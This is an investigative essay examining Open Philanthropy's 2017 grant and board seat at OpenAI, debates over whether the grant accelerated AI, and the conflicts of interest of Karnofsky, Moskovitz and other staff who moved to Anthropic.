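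The link to Open Philanthropy also became a liability for Toner. When OpenAI's lawyer questioned Sutskever under oath in October 2025, she asked whether Toner had been associated with Open Philanthropy, whether Open Philanthropy was associated with Karnofsky, and whom Karnofsky had married. She then asked about an article Toner had published in October 2023, which Sutskever remembered as praising Anthropic. The questions seem meant to suggest that Toner favoured a competitor. Sutskever's answers don't show that she did, but the questions illustrate why replacing a director who left over a conflict of interest with a former Open Philanthropy employee left room for similar concerns.

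Musk put $38 million into OpenAI in its early years, a little more than Open Philanthropy's grant, and later sued over OpenAI's change to a for-profit company. Critics asked why Open Philanthropy, a donor on a similar scale, had not at least commented or filed a brief. We found no public comment from Open Philanthropy on what the change meant for its grant. Staying out of a lawsuit between two competing AI developers may well have been wise, and a donor can disagree with a grantee without going to court.

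### What he has said since

Karnofsky has given at least two long interviews to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation whose largest funder in 2023 was Open Philanthropy. Both touch on the reasoning behind the OpenAI grant, but no statement about the grant itself was found in either, and none of the chapter headings mentions it.

The first, *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), came out in July 2023. Karnofsky listed ways a careful company at the frontier could do good, such as paying for safety research on its own models and influencing regulation. But he said that if it mostly wanted to win, it could displace someone who would have used the same money and expertise better, and could give everyone less time, when "we already might not have enough". This is a stronger warning than he gave Patel. He was careful not to recommend starting an AI company as a way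 to reduce risk, and thought that whether it would help depended on how the company balanced success against safety. He didn't apply this to OpenAI in the published highlights, although it's an obvious case.

The second interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, dates from July 2025, when Karnofsky was working at Anthropic. The host, Rob Wiblin, asked whether he had lost faith in unusual corporate structures, such as OpenAI's, as a way to restrain AI companies. Karnofsky said he was "less positive on it than I was". He recalled that around 2020 he had been "kind of desperate" for something solid to work on, because so many other efforts were achieving little or might even be harmful. Governance appealed to him because it is hard to undo, and because a company with an unusual structure might be able to give up profit for safety. He had since come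 to see such structures as a big risk that could go wrong in unexpected ways and provoke a backlash, though he did not call them useless. He now preferred safety measures that companies could try out and make cheap.

This is the closest Karnofsky has come publicly to drawing a lesson from the OpenAI board. It closely fits the events of November 2023 and gives a reason to act differently. But he did not connect it to the grant or to his own time as a director, and he had left Open Philanthropy more than a year earlier. It shows that one person changed his mind, which does not meet the test of a change in the funder's practice.

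Wiblin also asked how often work on AI backfires. Karnofsky thought almost anything in the field could have bad side effects, and said he had to live with the possibility that his overall impact would be negative. He put the chance that a given project helps the very long-run future only slightly above 50%. That is more candid than most funders would be, but too general to meet the test of saying what should have been done differently.

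It could even be a reason not to review anything, if nobody can tell whether a project helped. But Karnofsky accepted in the same exchange that people can be more confident about smaller-scale effects. Judging whether a director persuaded OpenAI to adopt a particular safeguard, for example, doesn't require predicting the next billion years.

### What a former director may disclose

OpenAI was founded as a Delaware non-profit. Directors of a Delaware corporation owe it a duty of loyalty, which generally includes keeping what they learn in the role confidential, and this obligation continues after they leave the board. Karnofsky probably can't publish board papers, describe private deliberations or repeat legal advice that OpenAI is entitled to keep secret. He may also have signed a separate agreement, although no evidence of one was found. His marriage makes any disclosure more delicate, because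 OpenAI could argue that the disclosure helped a competitor.

These duties don't stop him from discussing what Open Philanthropy expected in 2017, how its staff later rated the grant, what else the organization might have funded, or whether it would make the same choice again. He can also say which of OpenAI's public decisions he thinks were good precedents.

Toner's case gives some idea of how much a former director can say. She declined to discuss the specifics of Altman's removal in December 2023, but by May 2024 she was publicly accusing him of repeated dishonesty, in what Hetzner (2024) described as her first extensive remarks since the events. She had more to gain from speaking than Karnofsky does, because she was defending a decision that had made headlines around the world, and her example doesn't settle what the law would allow him to say. Karnofsky could more simply ask OpenAI for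 permission to describe his work on the board in general terms. We found no sign that he or Open Philanthropy has asked.

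## Would OpenAI have gone ahead anyway, as Dustin Moskovitz argues?

Moskovitz argued on the EA Forum that OpenAI would have gone ahead anyway. The thread began with someone asking how Open Philanthropy had used its influence through the board seat. He wrote a two-paragraph main reply and several shorter follow-ups, all by April 2024. These replies are the closest thing found to a public discussion of what would have happened without the grant.

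### What he wrote

Before replying, Moskovitz reread messages from around 2016 and talked the matter over with Karnofsky. He thought the critics had wrongly assumed that Open Philanthropy helped bring OpenAI into existence, and he put the chance of OpenAI not starting up without the grant at "effectively 0%". He thought OpenAI would most likely have run short of cash sooner, then raised money and created its for-profit company earlier than 2019, when it actually did so. He also thought the other early funders might have given more instead.

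Moskovitz is surely right that OpenAI would have started without the grant, since it had already existed for more than a year by March 2017. But as a commenter replied, few critics dispute this. They mostly think that without the grant OpenAI would have had less money, or would have had to accept worse terms from investors, and so would have moved more slowly. The commenter also wondered why OpenAI would give up a board seat if it had cheaper ways to raise money.

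Moskovitz answered that a young organisation gives up very little by granting a board seat, because founders routinely give them to major early investors. He summed up Altman's attitude at the time as "we'd love to have you. no worries if not." The commenter asked whether he thought OpenAI would have found a roughly equally good investment elsewhere, and that the grant therefore had basically no effect on acceleration. Moskovitz said yes, and added that he hoped Open Philanthropy's involvement had slowed things down.

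The 2017 grant page gives a slightly different account of how the deal began, in which OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research and Open Philanthropy responded by proposing the $30 million grant (Open Philanthropy, 2017). Both accounts could be true, since Altman may have been relaxed about a deal that OpenAI had initiated. Open Philanthropy could also have funded only safety research, an option Moskovitz didn't discuss. OpenAI might then have moved some of its own money from safety to other work, but a smaller, restricted grant would probably still have done less to speed up AI than $30 million in general support.

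Moskovitz's evidence came from messages that outsiders can't read, and the decision in question was Karnofsky's. Moskovitz had less to protect because neither he nor his foundation owns a stake in OpenAI, but he was still judging his own gift.

### Does more money buy more luck?

A second commenter suspected that the grant might have decided whether OpenAI succeeded. Before its cash ran out, OpenAI had to produce something impressive enough to attract a very large investor, which turned out to be Microsoft with $1 billion. Nobody could predict in 2017 which experiments would work. If an expensive one failed, the researchers might give up on the approach or adjust it and try again, depending on how much money they had left.

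The commenter compared this to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a breakthrough model. The chance of at least one winner in *n* draws is 1 − 0.99^*n*, so $30 million alone buys a 26% chance. But OpenAI had other money, and the grant's thirty extra draws only matter if all the others lose. The table shows how quickly the grant's effect shrinks as the number of other draws grows. The commenter didn't specify how many draws OpenAI could have afforded without the grant, so the baselines are illustrative.

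| Draws without the grant | Chance of a winner | Chance with 30 more draws | Gain from the grant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 26% | 26 points |
| 100 | 63% | 73% | about 10 points |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 99.997% | about 0.001 points |

Moskovitz called this a bad analogy. He had watched many funding rounds as a board member of Vicarious, an AI company that did nothing but research for most of its life. Raising money there, he wrote, took "someone getting excited about the story" and some smaller milestones. OpenAI had founders with excellent professional backgrounds. If it had run out of cash, it would have needed only another $30 million, at any valuation, to keep going until it had a better model to show.

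In terms of the urn, Moskovitz's point is that a lab that has drawn a hundred losing balls may find someone willing to pay for more draws. Suppose the chance of that is 90%, again only for illustration. Then OpenAI would have had a 3.7% chance of running out of money without a winner if it started with enough for 100 draws, and a 2.7% chance if it started with enough for 130. The grant would have lowered that chance by one percentage point instead of ten. So the disagreement is mostly about how easily OpenAI could have raised more money.

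Vicarious kept finding investors but never became a frontier AI company. Its history is decent evidence that a research lab can survive for years without a great success, although it is a single company, and one that did manage to raise money. It is less helpful on acceleration. Critics of the grant are worried about how soon OpenAI succeeded, and a lab that has to cut back while it looks for money may succeed later even if it never comes close to closing.

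### How easily could OpenAI have replaced the money?

Moskovitz thought OpenAI could have drawn on the "up to $1B" that its original funders, including Musk, had pledged. Most of that money never arrived. According to OpenAI (2024), the non-profit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else, or roughly $135 million in total. Open Philanthropy's $30 million was more than a fifth of that.

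With the full $1 billion, OpenAI would have been in the bottom row of the urn table, where the grant changes nothing. With about $105 million from other donors, it was much closer to the middle row. The grant's real effect would be smaller than ten points, because OpenAI couldn't spend every dollar on experiments and could try to raise more, but it isn't obviously negligible.

In 2017 Open Philanthropy was comfortable with the share of OpenAI's funding it was providing because OpenAI had significant other sources. That was reasonable when $30 million looked like 3% of what OpenAI would have, but the true share turned out to be about seven times that. A review in 2020 could have covered this difference and whether Open Philanthropy would have made the same offer had it known.

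The Verge's *Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017* reports that Altman testified at the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit that the suspension left OpenAI in "a very tough position", with "an extremely short runway of cash". OpenAI tried to raise $100 million in 2018 and got just under $50 million, with Good Ventures among the major donors. Altman had a motive to stress the hardship, since it helped explain why OpenAI turned to investors. But the missed target is a fairly hard fact, and a yearly instalment of $10 million would have been about a fifth of what OpenAI raised that year.

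Other donors seem unlikely to have made up the difference, since OpenAI asked donors for far more than $10 million extra in 2018 and didn't get it. Moskovitz's other scenario, an earlier turn to investors, is more plausible. OpenAI has written that its leaders realised early in 2017 that they would need billions of dollars for computing power. That July, Sutskever estimated that the hardware for AGI would cost less than $10 billion. Open Philanthropy's grant was 0.3% of that sum, and no gift of that size could have delayed OpenAI's turn to investors for long.

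### If the grant delayed the for-profit company

On a rough estimate, OpenAI without the grant would have created its capped-profit company in the second half of 2018, rather than announcing it in March 2019. In the LessWrong thread attacking the grant, Stephen Fowler cited a figure of $7.9 million for OpenAI's spending on cloud computing in 2017, about a quarter of its expenses. That puts total spending at around $32 million a year. If Open Philanthropy had paid two instalments, totalling $20 million, by the time of the announcement, the money would have covered seven or eight months at the 2017 rate, and fewer as OpenAI grew.

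A delay of a few months could be good news, because it would have postponed the investors' money that paid for much larger models. Moskovitz may have partly had this in mind when he hoped the grant had slowed acceleration, but he didn't explain, so he could equally have meant Karnofsky's influence on the board.

But in February 2019, just before it announced its for-profit company, OpenAI presented GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Asana Founder Dustin Moskovitz about AI, SaaS, and Safety* (October 2025), Moskovitz said that researchers who considered GPT-2's release dangerous did so because "it accelerated the race, it was the starting gun". If Open Philanthropy's money helped OpenAI reach GPT-2 while still a non-profit, the grant may have both postponed the for-profit company and hastened the race. But an OpenAI with investors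 in 2018 might have built something like GPT-2 even sooner.

The delay could also have changed the terms OpenAI got from investors. An organisation with cash and a good result can bargain harder than one about to run out of money. OpenAI might have used that bargaining power to raise more money, which would have sped it up, or to insist on capped returns and control by the non-profit. I think the second possibility is the best argument for the grant's money, as opposed to its board seat, but Moskovitz didn't make it.

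There is also a tension in his account, because the grant could have delayed the for-profit company only if OpenAI couldn't easily have found equally good money elsewhere. He can hold that OpenAI would have survived either way, but the grant had "basically no effect" only if the money was easy to replace.

### Endorsement and recruitment

Even if OpenAI didn't need the money, the grant may have given it something else. *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (Hoffman, 2017) raised this point within weeks of the announcement. Some people had called the seat cheap because $30 million was only 3% of OpenAI's expected endowment, but Hoffman thought the small share made it expensive. If the money meant little to OpenAI, then OpenAI was getting something else for the seat, and the obvious candidate was the public support of a leading funder of AI safety.

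This creates a dilemma for anyone who defends the grant. Either the money substantially expanded OpenAI, which Hoffman thought would increase the risks from AI, or it didn't, and what Open Philanthropy gave in exchange was its reputation. A commenter on Hoffman's post pointed out that the $1 billion pledged to OpenAI was not all cash on hand, and that $30 million might be a large share of the cash it did have. Hoffman replied that in that case the first objection, about expanding OpenAI, applied. OpenAI's later disclosures suggest that the commenter's guess was a good one.

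Another commenter asked for evidence that OpenAI needed anyone's approval, since it had famous founders and, as far as the commenter could tell, all the money and talent it wanted. A third said they had never met anyone who took OpenAI more seriously on safety because of Open Philanthropy. Hoffman worried more about newcomers a year later than about people who already followed the field. The newcomers would see Open Philanthropy funding OpenAI alongside established safety groups, hear no criticism from those groups, and conclude that everyone agreed.

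Moskovitz doesn't address this in his replies, and his description of Altman's attitude fits Hoffman's theory fairly well. An organisation that says it would love to have a particular donor but doesn't care much about the money presumably values something else about the donor. That could have been Karnofsky's advice or the connection to people who worked on AI safety, and neither has to be sinister.

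The effect on recruitment is probably the more serious issue, because Ryan Greenblatt's estimate of how much people from effective altruism sped up OpenAI was far larger than any estimate of the money's effect. Fowler claimed, from experience of conferences and job boards, that Open Philanthropy's relationship with OpenAI had led people to work there. Others on LessWrong have gone further, suggesting that the grant led people who might have denounced OpenAI to keep their doubts private or take jobs there instead. The person who proposed this admitted to being far from the events and didn't know whether the grant alone would have been enough.

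There is some evidence against a large effect. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, the two OpenAI researchers with the closest ties to Open Philanthropy, were already working there when it made the grant, so the grant can't have drawn them in. OpenAI was also one of very few places for doing safety research on leading models, so it would have appealed to safety researchers without any endorsement.

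Still, Open Philanthropy was counting on effects of this kind. It expected the partnership to make safety work more legitimate and to improve career options for people who wanted to do it. A funder that hopes its name will help safety researchers find good jobs at an AI company should also consider whether its name will help the company hire. The most direct test would be to ask people who joined OpenAI between 2017 and 2020 whether the grant affected their decision, but no such survey was found.

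### What could replaceable money buy?

If OpenAI could easily have found $30 million elsewhere, it had no financial reason to listen to Open Philanthropy. The more OpenAI needed the money, the more weight Karnofsky's views would have carried, but the more the grant would also have sped OpenAI up. This makes it hard to argue both that the money was trivial and that it bought valuable influence.

Karnofsky could have had influence because he was persuasive, or because there were few other directors. Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board* lists six directors at the end of 2017. After Musk left in February 2018 there were four, or five if Chris Clark, whose departure date is unknown, was still there. Of the four, Karnofsky was the only one who hadn't helped to found OpenAI. A seat on such a small board could give its holder a lot of influence regardless of who paid for what, and OpenAI was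 finishing its Charter a few weeks after Musk left.

On this view, though, the money was only a way to get the board seat, so it matters whether a smaller grant would have been enough. Altman's "no worries if not" doesn't sound as if he was holding out for $30 million, and a commenter on Hoffman's post speculated that OpenAI might have offered the seat for nothing if it could have done so without offending other groups.

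Moskovitz wrote that Karnofsky was "holding space for safety and governance concerns" and encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them. He wasn't sure what he could legally share, and he noted that it is hard to establish what difference one director makes. Those caveats are fair, but Karnofsky had planned to visit OpenAI about once a week, and one question Open Philanthropy meant to ask afterwards was whether the partnership had led to "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities". Moskovitz's description of Karnofsky's efforts doesn't show whether OpenAI did anything differently.

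Another participant in the thread recalled Ajeya Cotra, an Open Philanthropy researcher, saying that the seat had led to positive changes and that she didn't consider the grant a bad decision in retrospect. She reportedly couldn't describe the changes because of a non-disclosure agreement. This second-hand account is the only hint found that such an agreement exists. If it does, it would explain much of the vagueness, but it would also mean that Open Philanthropy bought influence on terms that prevented it from ever showing the public what that influence achieved.

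### His later remarks on OpenAI

Moskovitz has made only a few public remarks about OpenAI since, and none of those found revisits whether it would have gone ahead anyway. After the board failed to keep Altman out in November 2023, Moskovitz wrote on the EA Forum that it is "very hard to remove someone from power" without a smoking gun, citing Altman as an example. He was discussing how effective altruists might prevent future scandals, but the remark also counts against the view that losing the board seat was the real mistake.

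Moskovitz was less sure of himself in the 2025 interview with Stratechery. The interviewer, Ben Thompson, asked whether pushing Asana to adopt AI conflicted with funding AI safety. Moskovitz said that his links to AI developers were the harder problem, mentioning his role at Anthropic and adding that "we are early donors to OpenAI". He said that anyone who helps to create capabilities may be helping to create dangerous ones, and that even research meant purely for safety carries that risk. He called this a "super real tension" and said, "I don't feel super resolved".

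That doesn't contradict his forum comments, since he could be unsure about the general problem and still confident that one grant did no harm. But the tone differs from "effectively 0%", and he didn't say whether the OpenAI grant was one of the cases that troubled him.

In the same interview, Moskovitz described checking his past beliefs about AI. Around the time of GPT-2, he thought that language models couldn't do maths and would never scale. When he later went back to statements like these, he found that he had been "totally wrong" and worked through a set of assumptions that events had disproved. This is a good habit, and it is close to what Open Philanthropy had promised to do with the OpenAI grant. His early doubts also affect how much weight to put on his claim that OpenAI would have gone ahead anyway. Since he doubted that the technology would work, he may not have been looking for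 signs that $30 million could speed it up, and the messages he reread date from the same period or earlier.

By November 2026, Moskovitz's relations with OpenAI had soured. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) quotes a New York Times article reporting that he donated to OpenAI early on and fell out with its leaders as it became more of a business. In a statement about his investment in Anthropic, which went public the day the article appeared, Moskovitz said that Anthropic "and everyone else on the frontier should slow down and stop racing", which plainly includes OpenAI. No statement was found in which he explained the falling-out or said whether it had changed his mind about the grant.

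## What has been said about advisers, staff and grantees who went to AI companies?

Ryan Greenblatt guessed that people from the effective altruism movement brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years. If so, the careers of people around Open Philanthropy may matter more than its $30 million. Several of them founded or joined frontier AI companies, usually Anthropic. Some have explained their moves at length and taken the objections seriously, but they were speaking for themselves. Open Philanthropy's leaders have mostly presented the flow of safety researchers into AI companies as a success. We found no statement in which they weighed that success against the chance that it speeds the companies up.

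### The two advisers at OpenAI

Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano already worked at OpenAI when they were Open Philanthropy's technical advisers in 2017. Their case raises the worry that Open Philanthropy was taking technical advice from employees of an organisation it was about to fund, but it is a poor example of advisers leaving for industry.

In 2021 Amodei, his sister Daniela and five other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. Christiano left OpenAI the same year and founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that Open Philanthropy has funded. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) cites former employees who said Anthropic's founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders didn't take safety seriously enough and couldn't be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some also said that Dario Amodei and Altman had clashed personally. Most of Anthropic's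 early employees came from the AI safety community, and many from effective altruism.

Amodei's departure from OpenAI bears directly on the review that Open Philanthropy never published. The OpenAI grant ended in 2020, at about the time his group was deciding to leave. Open Philanthropy had wanted to know by then whether OpenAI was a significant positive force, and Amodei, one of its advisers, was about to give up on the company. He might have been wrong, or influenced partly by his quarrel with Altman, but few people were better placed to judge.

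Anthropic's founding also complicates the idea that safety-minded people make a company safer by working there. Some of the most senior ones at OpenAI concluded that they couldn't make it safer, and left to start a competitor. Anthropic may be more careful than OpenAI, but its founding added another company to the AI race.

### What Karnofsky disclosed

In early 2023 Karnofsky took a leave of absence from running Open Philanthropy to try working directly on AI risk. He planned to start with safety standards that AI companies would at first apply to themselves and that governments might later enforce. A reader on the EA Forum asked how he would handle his conflict of interest, since he had recently disclosed that his wife owned equity in OpenAI and Anthropic. The reader pointed out that OpenAI had made Daniela Amodei and her brother vice-presidents after Karnofsky joined its board. The reader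 also feared that companies would design self-regulation mainly to look helpful and keep governments away.

Karnofsky replied that his wife had made a legally non-binding pledge to donate 80% of her Anthropic equity, but had not pledged any of her OpenAI equity. He said he often opened meetings by mentioning the conflict of interest. He also said he might limit himself to an advisory role without formal powers, or decide that he couldn't work on standards at all. He didn't respond about Open Philanthropy's decision in 2017 to stop publishing most relationship disclosures, which the reader had also raised.

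Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy in April 2024 to become a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. He said he no longer had much to do with grants, but people were confused about this. That was a problem because philanthropy brings "particular power dynamics" he wanted to get away from. He thought his leaving would also benefit Open Philanthropy, especially as he was married to the president of a major AI company. He kept his seat on its board, at least for the time being. Moskovitz responded warmly, and credited Karnofsky with leading him and Tuna to causes such as AI that other advisers probably wouldn't have mentioned.

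Karnofsky's is the clearest case found of someone at Open Philanthropy changing jobs partly because of a tie to an AI company, and he gave his reasons plainly. The change came rather late, as his wife had co-founded Anthropic in 2021 and for the next two years he was the co-chief executive in charge of AI safety grants.

Another reader thought the move made the conflict worse, because Karnofsky would now be trying to influence national policy while standing to lose more from a pause in AI development than almost anyone. The reader asked whether he would do anything about it, such as selling the equity. Karnofsky answered that the decision was his wife's, that her shares carried important voting rights, and that selling them wouldn't make him impartial because he would still be married to Anthropic's president. He also said he would pause AI development if it were up to him, and that nearly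 everything he advocated would, if anything, reduce the value of the shares.

That last reassurance became harder to rely on once Karnofsky joined Anthropic at the start of 2025, which Fortune (2025) reported in February. That July he told 80,000 Hours that Anthropic should care a lot about winning the race and staying on the frontier. He may be right, and he still favoured a pause if everyone could be made to join it. But his family benefits financially if Anthropic succeeds, so he could no longer point out that his advice ran against his own interest.

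His reasons for taking the job were partly personal. He said that much of a non-profit's value is its neutrality, and that nobody would see him as neutral wherever he worked. He also said he would face the main downsides of working at Anthropic whether he worked there or not. He added that he didn't think everyone concerned about AI safety should follow him.

The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, put the family's stake in Anthropic at tens or possibly hundreds of millions of dollars. When he raised the money as a concern, Karnofsky called the concern "totally legitimate". He said he had never cared much about money but didn't expect anyone to believe him, and he advised listeners to judge his arguments with his incentives in mind. The stake has since grown far larger. At the price of Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026, the 80% of their equity that its seven co-founders had promised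 to give away was worth $112 billion, according to Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. If they hold equal shares, each would give $16 billion and keep $4 billion.

### Carlsmith's reasons for going

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who joined Open Philanthropy in 2019, led the team that investigated its main beliefs about AI. He left at the end of October 2025 to help Anthropic design the written principles for how its Claude models should behave. His post *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) is by far the fullest public discussion by anyone from Open Philanthropy of whether such a move is right. He showed it to communications staff at both organisations before publishing, but wrote that he was speaking only for himself.

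He went mainly because he thought he might do more good there than anywhere else, although he wasn't sure. He also thought his background suited the work, and he wanted to see up close the kind of company he had been writing about. He conceded that the work might matter less than it seemed, because telling an AI not to take over the world is easy and most of the danger may come from systems that disobey their instructions.

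Carlsmith then considered objections, the most serious being that Anthropic does more harm than good by intensifying the race and shortening the time to prepare. He thought Anthropic was probably good on balance, since a frontier company can do useful things that others can't and Anthropic is unusually likely to do them. He felt worse about the AI industry when he imagined it without Anthropic. He was less sure about Anthropic's overall effect than he wanted to be, but he didn't think his decision depended on it, because a person can do good inside a harmful organisation.

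That distinction is reasonable, and it resembles the one Karnofsky drew between the OpenAI grant and OpenAI's overall effect on the world. As with the grant, someone who joins a company that may be harmful overall needs to show what he changed there, and Carlsmith could not yet know what he would change.

Carlsmith more or less accepted some of the other objections. One was that Anthropic was already hiring a large share of the people who work on AI safety, which could encourage groupthink and make the field less willing to criticise the company. He agreed that this was a real downside and said he was "mostly just biting the bullet" on adding to it. To protect his independence, he had arranged to write freely on anything except his own work at Anthropic, and he said he would leave if the job kept him from writing in public as he wished. He also planned to arrange his finances so that he could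 afford to quit or to have his shares lose their value.

Some readers doubted that such precautions would be enough. One commenter wondered whether someone whose judgement could be swayed by shares was right for the job. Another replied that the danger is subtler than greed, because it will rarely be obvious that humanity's survival depends on a particular decision, and when the facts are that ambiguous, even honourable people tend to talk themselves into what suits them. The second argument seems better because it applies to people who are entirely sincere.

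Carlsmith put the probability that the technology being built by his new employer, Anthropic, and its competitors will destroy humanity's future in double digits. He wrote that no private company should be able to impose such a risk, and that Anthropic might at some point have to drop out of the race on its own. He hoped he would say so and leave if he came to think that joining had been a mistake.

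Carlsmith also recalled that his team at Open Philanthropy had early on wanted to explain its reasoning about AI so that a thoughtful outsider who didn't trust the staff could follow it and point out mistakes. With that aim, the team published long reports on how soon advanced AI might arrive and how dangerous it could be. No comparable report was found on whether Open Philanthropy's grants, or the people it hired and trained, were bringing advanced AI closer.

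### Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic

Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, alongside Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who now funds AI safety work. The investment was private, and no grant from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic was found.

One critic on LessWrong wrote that Karnofsky had advised Moskovitz to invest. If that is true, Karnofsky, who headed the funder's AI work, recommended his wife's company to the man who paid for that work. Tallinn corrected another detail in the same passage and did not dispute the claim about Karnofsky's advice, but he may not have known whether it was true. No confirmation from Karnofsky or Moskovitz was found.

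Moskovitz has said more about how he feels about his investment in Anthropic than about why he made it. On the company's first day of trading, he called for it to slow down, which is unusual for a major shareholder. But he didn't explain, either then or in his remarks to Stratechery, what he expected the money to do in 2021 or whether he thinks it sped anything up.

Tallinn has gone further in defending his own investment. He often hears that someone worried about AI shouldn't invest in it. He thinks critics usually exaggerate how much his money matters, but accepts that they have a point when one considers what would happen if everyone who thinks like him did the same. He summed up his policy as "invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety", and he believed Moskovitz followed a similar one.

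He gave three reasons for it. First, prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, so if he and Moskovitz had declined, venture capitalists would probably have funded Anthropic from the start. Second, he gives away more when he is richer. Third, safety work needs his money most if AI advances quickly, which is also when AI shares are likely to do well.

The last reason treats the investment as a kind of insurance, because a safety funder who owns no AI shares will be relatively poor when the work is most urgent. But shares in a large chip maker or cloud company would have provided some of the same insurance without helping to start a new competitor. The funder also has to be able to sell the shares in time. Tallinn admitted that his policy works badly if AI advances very fast, because shares in a private company are hard to sell, and Anthropic took five years to go public.

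His first reason is the argument Moskovitz made about OpenAI, but it is more convincing for Anthropic, which was a company with well-known founders and a product that investors could imagine. OpenAI missed its fundraising target as a non-profit in 2018. But if Anthropic could easily have replaced the money, the founders must have wanted these two investors for some other reason. Tallinn guessed that they didn't want venture capitalists' desire for profit to shape their early strategy. He also thought it plausible, though he wasn't sure, that pointing to investors who shared their concerns had helped Anthropic recruit its first employees.

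Hoffman raised the same question about endorsement over the OpenAI grant. Wei Dai, a computer engineer and longtime writer on AI risk, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic, largely because he didn't want to signal approval of the company's plans and was afraid that owning shares would bias what he thought and said about it. Tallinn said the same worry had made him hesitate, and that he had talked it over with two of the field's most prominent pessimists before investing. He still didn't think the world would obviously have been better if he had declined.

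The critic also asked him whether the safety work he had funded made up for the extra competition. He agreed that this was an open question, and said that uncertainty about whether they are doing good or harm comes up constantly when he and his colleagues decide on grants. No comparable statement by Moskovitz about Anthropic was found.

### Do safety staff help the companies compete?

Critics of these moves believe that someone who joins an AI company to make it safer will often also help it compete. Karnofsky described how this could happen in the interview with 80,000 Hours. He said companies generally want at least some good safety work, so when their safety researchers leave, they move people over from building more capable models. He warned that a safety researcher who joins a company they distrust may be "just offsetting that".

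Suppose a company is going to have 50 people working on safety, whatever it takes. If a charity trains 20 of them, the company can keep 20 of its own engineers on making its models more capable instead of moving them to safety. The charity has then added 20 people to work on capabilities and none to the safety team. But if the company would otherwise have left those 20 posts empty, the charity has added 20 safety researchers without speeding up AI development. Any real company probably falls somewhere in between, depending on how determined it is to fill the posts.

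Karnofsky meant this as a warning about less responsible companies. But a company that cares about safety is more likely to fill its safety posts anyway, so offsetting could be a bigger problem at Anthropic than elsewhere. The best reply is that a researcher who has thought about the dangers for years may do much better safety work than an engineer the company has just reassigned, and may object when others would keep quiet.

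Safety research can also improve AI products. Karnofsky mentioned several techniques for making models behave as intended, such as training them on people's ratings of their answers, which have spread across the industry. Some people think these techniques caught on because they made AI more useful, and that they did little for safety. He acknowledged the dispute but didn't try to settle it.

He still argued for working at a frontier company, because such a company can do things nobody else can. It can develop safety measures and make them cheap enough for competitors to copy. It can attract good staff by being responsible, which puts pressure on competitors to be more responsible too. And it can tell the world what the most powerful models are doing. His examples were Anthropic's filters against attempts to make Claude help with dangerous requests, and a system for studying how people use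 Claude while protecting their privacy.

He also argued that staying away from AI companies would achieve little. If everyone who shared his fears stayed away, he expected AI progress to slow slightly, because fewer talented people would be working on it. He would welcome the slower pace but thought the overall result would be bad, since the people left in charge would care less about the risks. He believed that many of them don't want to slow down at all, so nobody would follow Anthropic's example if it dropped out.

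In this substantial answer to the critics, Karnofsky accepted that some people motivated by safety are working on making AI more capable, and that AI would advance more slowly without them. He and Greenblatt therefore agree that the effect exists but disagree about its size. They were also talking about different periods. A few dozen gifted researchers could make a large difference to OpenAI when very few people knew how to build large language models, but would matter much less in 2025. If so, the moves most likely to have sped up AI are the early ones, which Open Philanthropy has discussed least.

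Karnofsky suggested that eight or nine out of ten safety-minded people should join the most responsible company they can find, and that one or two should go where nobody else is raising concerns, though he thought the second group tended to be disappointed. Carlsmith gave more weight to working outside the companies on ways to restrain them all. He thought restraint was extremely important, but that people inside could also promote it, for instance by sharing evidence of danger.

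Some researchers in the field have since turned against Anthropic. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is "the most likely company to get everyone killed". The company now has more than 5,000 employees, and former staff told her it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company still wants AI developers to compete on safety and remains true to its original vision. The criticisms make it riskier to assume that a company will stay careful because careful people founded it, though they don't prove that the early recruits made a mistake.

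### How the organisation counts these moves

Coefficient Giving's leaders treat a safety job at an AI company as a good result. In his March 2026 letter, Berger cited the MATS training programme as an early bet that succeeded. Open Philanthropy first funded MATS in 2019, granting it $250,000 when it was a side project of some students connected with a group at Stanford. The first cohort had five fellows. MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people each and accepts 4% to 7% of applicants.

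By MATS's own count, over 80% of its alumni work in AI safety and security. Berger added that these people now make up a good part of the safety teams at some leading companies and government bodies. He offered this as evidence of success, which it is if safety staff make companies safer without also making them faster. He didn't mention that the added speed could offset the safety gains.

The low acceptance rate makes the programme's effect, good or bad, harder to judge. People chosen over 15 or 20 other applicants are likely to be talented and determined, and many of them would have gone into AI without MATS. To the extent that this is true, critics shouldn't blame MATS for the work its alumni do at AI companies, and Coefficient Giving shouldn't take credit for it. A survey asking alumni what they work on now, and what they would have done without MATS, would help measure the programme's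 effect.

Berger disclosed in a footnote that his wife had joined MATS as a research manager in December 2025. Her job gives him a personal reason to think well of a programme he was presenting as a success.

In the same letter, Berger said he was sad to lose Carlsmith and two other senior researchers, Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson, but thought it a good sign that people could now do such work elsewhere. He named two research organisations, Forethought and METR, as excellent places to do it. He didn't mention that Carlsmith had gone to Anthropic, so he missed an obvious chance to say what he thinks of senior staff joining frontier AI companies.

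Berger said that AI companies had become competitors for staff. Coefficient Giving spent years expanding the supply of safety researchers, but some of the people it tries to hire believe they could do about as much good in a safety job at a large AI company, where they could earn millions of dollars a year. It won't match that pay but is considering raising its own, and Berger expected to help other safety organisations raise theirs.

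### "Definitely not the Anthropic Foundation"

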